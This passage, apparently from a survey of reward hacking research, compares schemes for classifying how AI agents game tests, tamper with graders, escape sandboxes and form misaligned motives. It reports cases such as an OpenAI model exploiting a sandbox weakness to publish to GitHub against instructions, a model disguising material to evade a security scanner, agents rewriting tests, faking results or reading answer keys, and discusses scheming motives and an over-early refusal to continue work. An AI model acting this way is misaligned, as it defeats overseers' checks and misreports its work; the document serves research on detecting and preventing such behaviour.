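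Extra thinking time has a weaker effect. All six models in the relevant test gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models game tests simply because they have more time to think of ways to do it.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that more capable models hack less. They gave coding agents 30 large tasks, such as building a database or an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. The measure of hacking was the difference between the two pass rates:

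gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Nearly all the models did very well on the visible tests. More capable models, as measured by a general knowledge benchmark, did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller, though never zero.

But the gap measures more than cheating. One database handled each command alone but failed when a query combined several. It passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits were rare. A weaker model may have a large gap simply because it is worse at building databases. The two results are also compatible because capability and training pressure are different. Reinforcement learning could make a particular model game tests more even if capable models generally have smaller gaps.

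*SpecBench* offers more direct evidence about pressure from search, in which a program repeatedly prompts an agent to improve its code and chooses which version to build on. More search did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. If the early versions had merely been unfinished, more search should have closed the gap.

In one run, the task was to build a compiler. An early version was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version contained a table of stored answers to the visible tests, and it passed 97% of those but none of the hidden ones. The search program selected the later version because it scored higher on the visible tests.

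The excess label fits this run because stopping the search earlier would have left a partly working compiler. The visible tests were also an incomplete target, but adding more of them did not reliably fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 percentage points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task rose by 25 points. Using tests the agent had never seen to choose between versions would have been a better safeguard.

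### An hour spent getting around a restriction

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the other kind of excess, in an agent working on a task. The agent was an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. One of its tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a new way to adjust the learning rate during training, which led to a significant improvement.

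The model was told to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. Instead, it followed the contest's instructions, which tell participants to submit results on GitHub as a pull request, a public proposal to change a project's code. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. It spent an hour finding a weakness that let it reach GitHub, then published the result.

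OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it. One of them came from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which used the method.

This case clearly meets the test for excess. Earlier OpenAI models also tried to submit a pull request, but gave up when the sandbox stopped them. Had this model done the same, the improvement would have been just as useful to OpenAI and would have stayed private. The many hours of research before the model met the restriction were fine, and only the hour it spent afterward was a problem.

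The case also fits the "wrong target" category, because the two sets of instructions conflicted. Even if the sandbox had allowed access to GitHub, publishing the result there would have been wrong, because OpenAI had said "only to Slack". A person would probably have seen that a direct instruction from an employer overrides the general rules of a contest. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model noticed the conflict, but it reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so the model may have lost track of the Slack instruction. That would make the choice of target a mistake, but it wouldn't explain why the model tried to get around the sandbox.

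Whether the method label applies depends on whose goal the record uses. The contest's rules made a public submission the desired result, so only the route to it was wrong and the failure was one of method. OpenAI's instructions ruled out the submission however the model made it, so the label doesn't apply to the submission itself. The escape from the sandbox still needs its own entry. If the model had used the same weakness to send the result to Slack, the destination would have been right but the method still wrong.

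The conflicting instructions need a rule for which one takes priority, and the weakness in the sandbox needs fixing. But clearer instructions would not stop the model from spending an hour on some other obstacle, and a repaired sandbox may have other weaknesses. Classifying the failure as excessive pursuit is a reason to also make the agent stop and report when it meets a restriction.

Long effort alone doesn't justify the label. The AI company Prime Intellect ran coding agents on the same contest and found that OpenAI's Codex never stopped but could spend hours on the same narrow set of adjustments. Those hours were wasteful, but Codex was doing what the researchers had asked. Anthropic's Opus stopped too soon, repeatedly refusing to continue a task that was supposed to run unattended. A record should therefore note when an agent first met a restriction and what it did next, as well as the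 total time.

Another of OpenAI's cases shows why the sequence of actions matters. A model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked its first attempt. It should have stopped there. Instead, it disguised the blocked material and openly said it was doing so to avoid the scanner. OpenAI notes that individual steps in such a run can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

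OpenAI paused access to the model and addressed its persistence by training it to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until a user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. Giving a model an acceptable way to stop can also help, as it did in ImpossibleBench. In the tests of reasoning models, gaming fell substantially but did not disappear when a model could decline a task it could not complete.

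## Wrong method and the part of the process that was exploited

When the result would have been acceptable but the method was not, the next thing to record is which part of the process the system exploited, because that part usually needs repair.

### Gaming a reward and tampering with it

An agent can raise its score by exploiting the reward as it stands, or by interfering with whatever produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call the second kind tampering. They analyse it with causal diagrams, which in simplified form look like this:

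intended goal → grader → score

action → world → observation → score

Each arrow means that one thing affects the next. Designers build the grader to reflect their goal. The agent's actions change the world, and the grader receives an observation of the world and turns it into a score.

An agent that games the reward uses only these arrows. The CoastRunners boat did hit the targets, and the game did award points for them. Tampering needs an extra arrow. In reward function tampering, the arrow runs from the action to the grader, as when an agent edits the code that computes its score. In input tampering, it runs from the action straight to the observation, so the grader works correctly but on false information. A self-driving car would do this if it exploited a fault in its GPS receiver to make it look as if it had arrived.

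Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The score at each step is

score = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The reward gives each diamond a weight a and each rock a weight b, and the designers want a = 1 and b = −1. The weights start out wrong, so rocks are rewarded, and a user corrects them if the agent passes by. Two other tiles flip the signs of a and b when the agent steps on them. An agent that maximizes its score sets both weights to 1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds. In a second version, the grader counts only the diamonds that appear in the agent's observations, and the agent can make those observations show diamonds that aren't there.

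Dharna and colleagues describe a case of input tampering from real training. An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, which no earlier method had managed, but it never left the first level. It had learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations. While the player hallucinates, the game draws each monster as a random one. Eventually something next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and this counted as success because the reward code checked only what the game had drawn.

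Whether an act is tampering depends on what the designers were assuming. In the grid, they assumed that the agent would not avoid the user or step on the sign tiles. Without that assumption, stepping on a sign tile is just another move. Inputs raise the same difficulty, since an agent that turns its head also changes what its camera sees, and nobody would object to that. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only when it goes beyond the range of variation the designers intended. They are also not quite consistent about gaming. They first say that tampering excludes it, and later call input tampering a specific variety of it. It is safer to record what the agent altered, which may be the grader, its inputs or neither. (When a regulator does the altering, this is the causal form of Goodhart's law.)

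Reward function tampering and input tampering need different remedies. For reward function tampering, one option is an agent that judges its plans by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by rewriting the function later. Such an agent can still resist correction. In the grid, one version avoids the user because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks later. Another version plans as if its current reward function will stay in force, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects it, and it gathers diamonds. Neither design prevents input tampering. For that, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's whole history or on its beliefs about the world, instead of on the latest observation.

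### Four places to exploit

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits, and arrange the answers in four levels.

| Level | What the model exploits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | A reasoning model fills its answer with repeated self-corrections, which look like careful thought |
| Representation | Shortcuts that the score can't tell from real work | A model describes a picture from what such pictures usually contain, ignoring the image |
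| Evaluator | Weaknesses of the judge | A model labels its simple puzzles as advanced, and the judge believes the labels |
| Environment | The tools, tests, logs or sensors around the task | A coding agent rewrites a test so that it always passes |

The puzzle example is a real case that Dharna and colleagues describe. One language model wrote programming puzzles, and a second judged which skills each puzzle required. The first began adding comments that listed skills the code didn't require, and the second included those skills in its judgments. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

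The scheme helps locate a weakness, but it doesn't separate wrong methods from wrong targets. Padding an answer is a feature-level exploit, but the target is wrong, because a longer answer would be no better even if the model had reached that length honestly. A correct answer with invented reasoning comes from a wrong method, because the same answer would have been fine with real reasoning.

One behaviour can also belong to two levels. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy as a feature-level exploit, but then distinguish two forms. In the shallow form, the model inserts phrases such as "I agree with your perspective". In the deeper form, it builds arguments that suit the user's beliefs and leaves out the evidence against them. They think simple penalties can fix only the shallow form, so the choice of repair depends more on the level than on the name "sycophancy".

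Different schemes can also classify the same case differently. In a 2017 experiment, people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Wang and colleagues list camera-angle tricks at the environment level, while Dharna and colleagues class this one as a flawed reward because human judgement was the reward. In the causal diagram it is arguably input tampering, though the robot did nothing to the camera. The researchers repaired the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth, which improved the observation.

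### Do more capable models move up the levels?

Wang and colleagues say that exploitation escalates from the first level to the fourth as models become more capable. If so, weak systems should rarely exploit their environment, and strong ones should rely less on surface features. Both predictions have clear exceptions.

Dharna and colleagues retell one exception from 2002, in which researchers used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal. The algorithm found a circuit that worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. It had no understanding of radio, but it could exploit the laboratory because it was running on physical hardware there. Sycophancy is an exploit from the lowest level, yet the survey by Wang and colleagues itself cites evidence that larger models are more sycophantic, because they are better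 at working out what a user believes.

The Reward Hacking Benchmark, by Thaman, allows a more direct test. It gave multi-step tasks, such as searching logs and speeding up programs, to 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. Every task had an honest solution and some shortcuts. A hidden check determined whether the final result was correct, and a separate set of rules searched the models' logs for exploits. The table shows six of the models.

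| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit | Main exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0% | None |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | Tampering, skipped steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | Skipped steps, tampering |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | Leaked answers, parser tricks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | Leaked answers |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between tasks solved and exploit rate is only about 0.26, which is hard to distinguish from zero in such a small group. The type of exploit does change roughly as the survey predicts. The four models with low but nonzero rates mostly read answers that had been left accessible, while tampering was common among the models with the highest rates. But one DeepSeek model tampered and the other mostly didn't, even though they are only about three points apart in tasks solved. The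 difference in their later training is the more likely reason.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 0% to 1.8%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (from 0% to 1.2%). Neither of those two increases is significant on its own, but the overall pattern is. The median honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones, so the models may have taken more shortcuts because honest solutions took more work. If so, a more capable model might cheat less on a given task because the task is easier for it.

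Some evidence supports this. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in training that combined images and text, larger models hacked less, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a model with 32 billion parameters, an improved reward and clean data. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, stronger models also did better, but the gap between visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the program. With each tenfold increase in code, the threshold for the worst tenth of gaps rose by about 27 percentage points. Larger models may therefore hack less on today's tasks but still hack a great deal on the longer tasks people later give them.

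Capability seems to limit which exploits a system can find. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held the solution. The experimenters hid the solution file at six levels of difficulty, from easy to find to encrypted and deeply buried. The average hacking rate fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. Similarly, earlier and weaker methods had never found the NetHack agent's hallucination trick.

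The evidence supports a narrower claim than the survey's. Capability and access determine which exploits a model can use, but whether it uses them depends heavily on its training and on how hard the task is to do honestly. An incident at the environment level is therefore weak evidence that the model was unusually capable.

### Schemes built from transcripts

The four levels came from theory. Other researchers started with records of what coding agents did. Thaman uses six categories:

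- **Leakage.** The agent takes the answer from material near the task that was not part of the problem.
- **Tampering.** It changes the code or settings that measure its work.
- **Sequence manipulation.** It skips required steps and makes up their results.
- **Proxy gaming.** It exploits a shallow check, for instance by submitting a file with the right format and no content.
- **Special-casing.** It writes a solution that works only for the visible tests.
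- **Denial of evaluation.** It disrupts the grading, for instance by crashing the grader.

The classification depends on what the agent did to the grading process, as recorded in the logs. In one run, classified as leakage, o3 had to search a large log file for matching records, which takes about eight tool calls. It found an index prepared for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. In another run, classified as sequence manipulation, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It saw that the checker looked only for certain numbers and a model file, so it made up plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. "Proxy gaming" would describe this second run just as well.

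A run can fall into several categories. Thaman records them all and picks a main one by a fixed order of priority, with tampering first and special-casing last. Counted by main category, sequence manipulation was the most common, at 31% of exploits. The main text puts leakage second at 24%, while a chart caption puts tampering second at 19%. Both say that the top two categories make up more than half of exploits, which is true only if leakage is second.

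These categories are useful because several of them suggest a repair. When Thaman removed the index from o3's reach, o3 did the search as intended. Four protections together, including restricted file access and a grader outside the agent's workspace, cut the overall exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. No single protection achieved more than about half of that reduction. With all four in place, the share of tasks solved barely changed, which suggests that the models could usually have done the work without cheating.

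In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) started from the tasks instead of the models. They told agents to look for ways to pass 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without solving them as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round, they had found 331 tasks that agents could demonstrably cheat on and 3,632 successful exploits. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

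Each exploit received one or more of eleven labels based on the agent's strategy, for a total of 6,447 labels, or nearly 1.8 per exploit. The most common, "hollow implementation", covers 2,243 runs in which the program passed its tests but contained no real logic. This label describes the product, while others describe how the agent produced it (reading an answer key), what the agent altered (system programs) or how it presented the result (passing off an exploit as legitimate). A single run could easily fit all four descriptions, so overlap is inherent in the scheme.

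Because the prompt asked for exploits, the counts don't measure how often agents cheat unprompted. They are also an imperfect measure of ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in about 42% of these runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 2%, and the difference may partly reflect how willing each model was to go along with the request. The collection does show that the tasks have weaknesses, and its authors suggest that benchmark maintainers use it as a list of things to fix.

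The most detailed scheme is for code. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 types of exploit in ten broader categories. It sorts them by the part of the coding work that the agent games, such as the tests, the quality of the solution, the information available to the agent or the environment in which the program runs. In one example, a user wants faster code and the assistant raises the time limit instead. The paper's dataset, TRACE, has 517 runs, 249 of them harmless.

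Deshpande and colleagues wrote their list of 54 types first and then had Claude Opus 4.5 generate runs to fit it. Three software engineers checked the results and accepted about 81%. The dataset is therefore a good test of whether a detector recognizes these types, but it can't show how common they are or whether the list is complete. Even with such narrow types, about 39% of the runs needed more than one label. The most common pair was changing a test and writing code to suit a particular test.

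| Scheme | What decides the category | Categories | Where the cases came from | Several labels per run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | What logged actions did to the grading process | 6 | Agents with an ordinary task prompt | Yes, with one main label |
| Bercovich and colleagues | The agent's strategy | 11 | Agents told to find exploits | Yes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | The part of the coding work that the agent gamed | 54 types in 10 groups | Runs written to fit the list | Yes |

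The three schemes roughly agree about o3 and the index. The case is leakage in Thaman's scheme, and it fits the label for reading answer keys in *Terminal Wrench* and the information-leakage group in TRACE. The older division between gaming and tampering handles it less well. The agent did not tamper, because it changed neither the grader nor the grader's inputs, but calling the behavior gaming leaves out that the agent had access to something it should never have seen. In the causal diagram, the fault is an unwanted arrow from the grader back to the agent.

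Researchers also have to decide whether a forbidden act counts as hacking when the answer is right. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any change to a test's expected results as hacking, even in runs where the model also produced a correct solution, because the policy shown to the agent banned the act itself. Thaman likewise scores correctness and exploitation separately. Separate scoring suits the method label, but it makes the label depend on each study's rules. For example, the first study allowed the agent to read the test files, while the second counted reading the grader's index as an exploit.

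A transcript may not contain the evidence these schemes need. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) points out that transcripts usually omit which files the grader read and where the score came from. Its system records such events on the computer that runs the test. It was 96% accurate at telling whether an agent had used a weakness or only had access to one, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only the transcript. In one run, the agent tried to edit some stored files and gave up, and the edit never reached the grader. Someone reading only the agent's commands might have attributed the passing score to that edit, but the agent had cheated in another way.

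### Change the reward or the environment

Dharna and colleagues' coarser division between flawed rewards and flawed environments may be enough for people who have to fix a failure. They give one example of each, both from a project that trained agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. At first the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies have shields that recover, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of winning. The reward was flawed because it targeted damage, when the researchers wanted the agents to win.

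In other experiments, without the extra reward for damage, the agents learned to raise their scores by running out of the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought well, so training seemed to be going well. This was a failure of method because winning was the right target, and the researchers would have been happy if the agents had won the battles themselves. The researchers fixed the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer took over.

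Dharna and colleagues admit that the boundary between their two categories is "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment define a task together. They say they would have classed the same behaviour as a flawed reward if the researchers had penalized agents for leaving the area. In a hide-and-seek experiment, the hiding team picked up a wall and ran away with it forever. This case could also have gone in either category, because the researchers responded with both a fence and a penalty for going too far.

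This is a weakness if the aim is to choose a repair, because a category that depends on the repair can't be assigned until afterwards. The test for a wrong method avoids this problem because anyone can apply it before fixing anything. For the agents that left the battlefield, it points to the environment, whichever repair the researchers chose. The test is less decisive for hide-and-seek, because staying hidden was the right goal and running away is a normal way to hide. Somebody has to ask the designers whether they objected to the running or only to the endless space.

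### Is every wrong method a wrong target?

A sceptic could say that the whole category is unnecessary. If a coding agent passes its tests by rewriting them, the reward should have included a rule against it:

new score = old score − penalty × (number of rules broken)

If the penalty is large enough, rewriting the tests no longer increases the agent's total reward. On this view, the agent was pursuing a bad target, and "wrong method" just means that the designers left a rule out of the reward.

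A result from Everitt and colleagues partly supports the sceptic. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, there is a reward function that gives reward only as long as the agent has acted in that way, provided the reward can depend on everything the agent has done and observed. Designers can therefore, in principle, write the permitted method into the reward. This is seldom useful in practice, because anyone who could specify the right behaviour in such detail could more easily program it directly.

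The argument also fails for reward function tampering. Everitt and colleagues note that the original reward function can't penalize an agent after it has been replaced. The penalty in the formula above is part of the score, so an agent that rewrites the code computing the score can also remove the penalty. Enforcing the rule requires something the agent can't reach, such as a grader on a separate machine.

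The sceptic's description is defensible for other failures, but it is little help in repairing them. Zheng and colleagues put two failures in the same category only if they break the same boundary and call for the same evidence and the same repair. They describe two runs that received full marks from a properly isolated grader. In one, an agent had to prove a theorem in a language that a computer can check. The file it submitted contained a setting that switched off part of the checking, and the grader accepted an invalid proof. In the other, an agent had to work out which records in a telecom database belonged together. It found the hidden answers online and submitted them in the required format.

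The two runs need different fixes, although in both the reward could be said to lack a rule. The first needs a grader that takes no settings from the work it is grading. The second needs the answers kept off the network or a check on how the agent got them. A stricter test of the final result would have caught the invalid proof but not the copied records, because those answers were correct.

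## When the categories do not fit what the system learned

The steps so far are for checking whether a trained system pursues the right objective, which assumes that it pursues one. Training may instead produce a habit, a mixture of motives, or an interest in the score itself. These are all learned drives, meaning lasting dispositions formed in training. Two systems with different drives can fail in the same way now and in different ways later, so a label based on the current failure may predict the next one poorly.

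### What reward does to a network

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people misunderstand reward. They tend to assume that an agent trained on reward will come to want it. But in the common training methods known as policy gradients, reward only determines how strongly an update reinforces what the agent just did:

change in θ ∝ R × ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

The term ∇ log π_θ(a | s) is the direction to change the network's parameters, θ, to make action a more likely in situation s. The return, R, sets the size of the change. The formula does not require the network to represent R, or even to receive it as an input.

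Turner's example is an agent whose trainer presses a reward button each time it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, perhaps one that recognizes trash and another that reaches for it. Suppose the agent later realizes it could press the button itself. Training has never reinforced thoughts about the button, so the agent has no particular reason to press it. An agent that cares about clearing up trash might even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the agent care about buttons instead.

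Turner argued that selecting agents with high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies it, like the colour of the red doors in Hubinger and colleagues' mazes. Evolution likewise selected humans for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many children as possible.

The argument concerns policy gradients, which limits how widely it applies. In a reply cited by *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, the writer Gwern says that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The argument also fits language models less well than other agents. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could then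 strengthen. Turner later accepted this point, but he still expected that ordinary training would not produce a system that puts reward ahead of doing the task.

Turner's argument therefore does not establish what any particular system wants, but it does show that "the boat wanted points" is a guess. The CoastRunners agent may only have had a strong habit of turning left at certain places, which its reward had reinforced.

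### Hacking learned from honest answers

Two researchers mentored by Turner tested a related idea in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with a set of tests that included one wrong test. To pass every test, the model had to special-case its code, for example by returning the wrong answer for one input. The researchers counted such special-casing as a hack.

The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case, and it special-cased 28% of the time. They then drew ten answers to each problem, picked honest ones, used a second model to find any remaining hacks, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 honest examples, which they trained the model to imitate in two ways. One version kept the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt, and the other removed it, so that the model appeared to be answering an ordinary request.

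The model trained with the instruction hacked less than before, but the one trained without it hacked significantly more on new problems of the same kind, even though it had learned only from honest answers.

The researchers attribute this to the reasoning that came before each answer. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one example, the task was to find the smallest of three numbers. The model's reasoning identified a test that expected the wrong answer and discussed working around it, but the model still wrote the correct function. The researchers concluded that training had reinforced a habit of reasoning about how to satisfy the tests, and that this habit later led to hacks.

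They also trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Training with the instruction removed raised GPT-4o's rate of hacking and lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which were high before training. In every model, it led to more hacking than training with the instruction kept.

Readers of the results raised several objections:

- **Missed hacks.** The second model might have let some through. The researchers had found two or three by hand and removed them. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where nobody needed to judge what counted as a hack.
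- **Contaminated text.** Anything a model writes under an instruction may carry traces of it, and developers already use such text to train models to act as if they had received the instruction. This makes the result less surprising, though here it survived the removal of every answer in which the instruction had visibly worked.
- **A missing control.** Nobody had trained a model on the answers without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the researchers' explanation would be wrong or incomplete. They agreed that this test would be valuable.
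- **An unfair comparison.** The researchers said that their method produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on nothing but hacks. But that ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests, so the model may only have learned to obey it.

Another reader questioned whether the result supports Turner's broader view. Training on a line of written reasoning makes that text more likely, but the update may do this through a different internal computation from the one that first produced the text. The experiment is therefore better evidence about written reasoning than about what happens inside the network.

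The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models hack today, but the experiment is still hard to classify. The reward for final answers was sound, because training rewarded the model for imitating honest answers and a hack scores badly by that standard. That leaves goal misgeneralization, which requires a new situation, but the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. There is also little sign that the model learned a goal rather than a habit of thinking about tests.

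The training objective was still at fault, since it rewarded the model for imitating the suspect reasoning as well as the honest answers. But someone who saw only the label "faulty reward" would search the data for dishonest answers and find none. It is more useful to record that the answers were honest and that nobody had screened the reasoning.

### How different motives survive the same training

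*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) explains how to reason about what a system learned in training without assuming it has a single goal. The model starts from "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a system that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that makes the system favour actions it believes will bring about some outcome.

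Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. The chain of causes looks like this:

motive → code → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → long-term effects

To predict how well a motive will survive, we work out what it would make the agent do, then trace the effects of that behavior to see how much influence the motive ends up with. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the reward model gives up to 1 point.

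| Motive | Code it produces | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the developers intended | Honest code and a plain note about the failed test | 9 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Get high reward | Special-cased code with a confident summary | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Gain power after training | The same | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| Pass tests and please the reward model | The same | 10 | 0.9 | 10.9 |

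The intended motive scores lower than the other three because the reward is flawed. Those three score equally well, and are examples of the three groups that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else that is a close cause of their own selection. Schemers want something that their influence would later bring about, and seek reward as a means to it. Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives that together earn the maximum reward.

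How well a reward-related motive survives training can depend on what the agent is able to do. An agent that wants a high number in the log files might edit the logs, but this would earn no extra reward if it didn't change the reward that training uses. If the agent can't edit the logs, its best option is to pass the tests, and training then strengthens the motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris compare their approach to Bayesian updating, which also shows why training behaviour can't identify the motive. For any two motives A and B,

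odds after seeing the behaviour = odds before × P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)

If both motives would produce the same behaviour on the training tasks, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, so more transcripts from those tasks won't help distinguish the motives.

People then have to rely on prior expectations, which conflict. A single general goal may be simpler to represent than many narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are far more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than versions of fitness-seeking. But a schemer has to work out each time why reward serves its goal, and training may favour motives that are faster because they skip this step. Narrow habits are faster still. Current models are also not trained hard enough to reach the maximum reward, so motives from earlier training, including the intended ones, may survive even though they earn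 less reward.

The groups are also less uniform than the table suggests. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes agents that seek the total reward from a run from those that seek the return on each action:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.8 and an agent can have either 4 points now or 6 points two steps later. An agent that seeks discounted return values the later reward at 0.8² × 6 = 3.84, so it takes the 4 points. An agent that seeks total reward waits for the 6. If the only reward comes at the end of a run, as is standard for language models, the two agents behave the same way.

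A third kind of fitness-seeker wants to remain in use, even if that means less reward. Developers might try to distinguish it from one that wants immediate reward with an "honest test", in which they truthfully offer a system control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A system that wants immediate reward should accept, even if it knows the developers will then retrain it. One that wants to remain in use should decline, and so should a schemer or a well-behaved system. Accepting is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but declining isn't strong evidence of safety, also because a system might decline if it doesn't believe the offer. Training a system to pass such tests may only teach it to distrust developers or to hide its motives better.

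A mistaken belief can produce the same behaviour as a bad motive. Mallen and Shlegeris note that an agent penalized for not special-casing a faulty test may learn that developers want special-casing. Telling the agent that they don't should correct this belief, but would have less effect on an agent that wants to pass the tests regardless. CheatBench in effect tested for this difference by adding "Don't cheat!"

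The model has weaknesses. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that their definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behaviour, so finding a motive that fits an incident proves very little. They also assume that the order of events in training doesn't matter much. But if developers penalize an agent early for a hack, it may never try that hack again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Developers also repeatedly test a system and change its training before release, which can remove bad motives or select for those that are harder to notice.

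### A wrong concept or a shifting balance?

Soares (2023) objects in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that people use "goal misgeneralization" for two different failures. Both involve an AI that makes people happy during training by telling jokes, buying flowers and listening to their troubles. In the first, the AI cares about a concept of happiness that matches ours only in ordinary circumstances. Once it is powerful enough, it locks people in cells and drugs them with opiates. In the second, the AI never cared about happiness. Its behaviour came from a balance of other drives, such as wanting energy and memory, and that balance shifts when the AI gains new abilities.

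Soares argues that the two cases need different solutions. In the first, developers have to make the AI's concept correct, even in extreme situations that training never covered. In the second, they have to get the AI to care about one thing instead of a mixture that happens to produce the right behaviour. He thinks "misgeneralization" fits the second case especially badly. People who use contraception were never pursuing genetic fitness, so they haven't extended a concept of it in the wrong direction.

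In the comments, a researcher who worked on the CoinRun experiment replied that the first case is misspecification, not goal misgeneralization. If developers reward an agent for making people happy, and it does so by drugging them, it is still doing well on the training objective. He called the second case misgeneralization.

That reply is right only if the reward would be high for the drugged prisoners. If the reward comes from asking people how happy they feel on a scale of 1 to 10, the prisoners may well answer 10, and the reward would be at fault. If it comes from raters who watch what the AI does, they would presumably give the cells a very low score. The AI would still have the wrong concept of happiness, but the fault would lie in what it had learned. Soares is classifying what is inside the system, while the researcher is asking how the reward would score its behaviour, so an incident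 needs an answer to both questions. The researcher conceded that his paper's definition has flaws, including that it is "sketchy" to apply a reward function outside the situations it was built for.

Another commenter thought the difference was only one of degree, since in both cases the AI has a wrong goal, which may be simple or complicated. It is hard to say where one complicated goal ends and several simple ones begin, but the distinction helps predict what will set off a failure. The shield-gathering agent in the experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues is a small example of a shifting balance. It failed when shields stopped being useful, and better examples of what an apple is would not have prevented this.

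The dispute is partly about the word "misgeneralization". Several commenters defended it as a neutral description of a system that learned in one setting and behaved in an unwanted way in another. One suggested "malgeneralization", to avoid implying that there is a single correct way to generalize. Both words can describe the system's behaviour without identifying the drive behind it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

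Researchers can distinguish motives that produce identical behaviour by creating a situation in which those motives would lead to different actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the study that Rogero describes, did this with OpenAI's o3. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

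The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, so that the models absorbed the claims in them as background knowledge. The documents described what people or graders preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences. The researchers couldn't just state the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognize the test. In one trial, a model chose the users' preferred style, reasoning that graders would reward it for siding with users.

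For each comparison, they trained two copies of a model. One learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and users preferred single ones. The other learned the reverse. The basic measure is the difference in how often the two copies used double quotation marks:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

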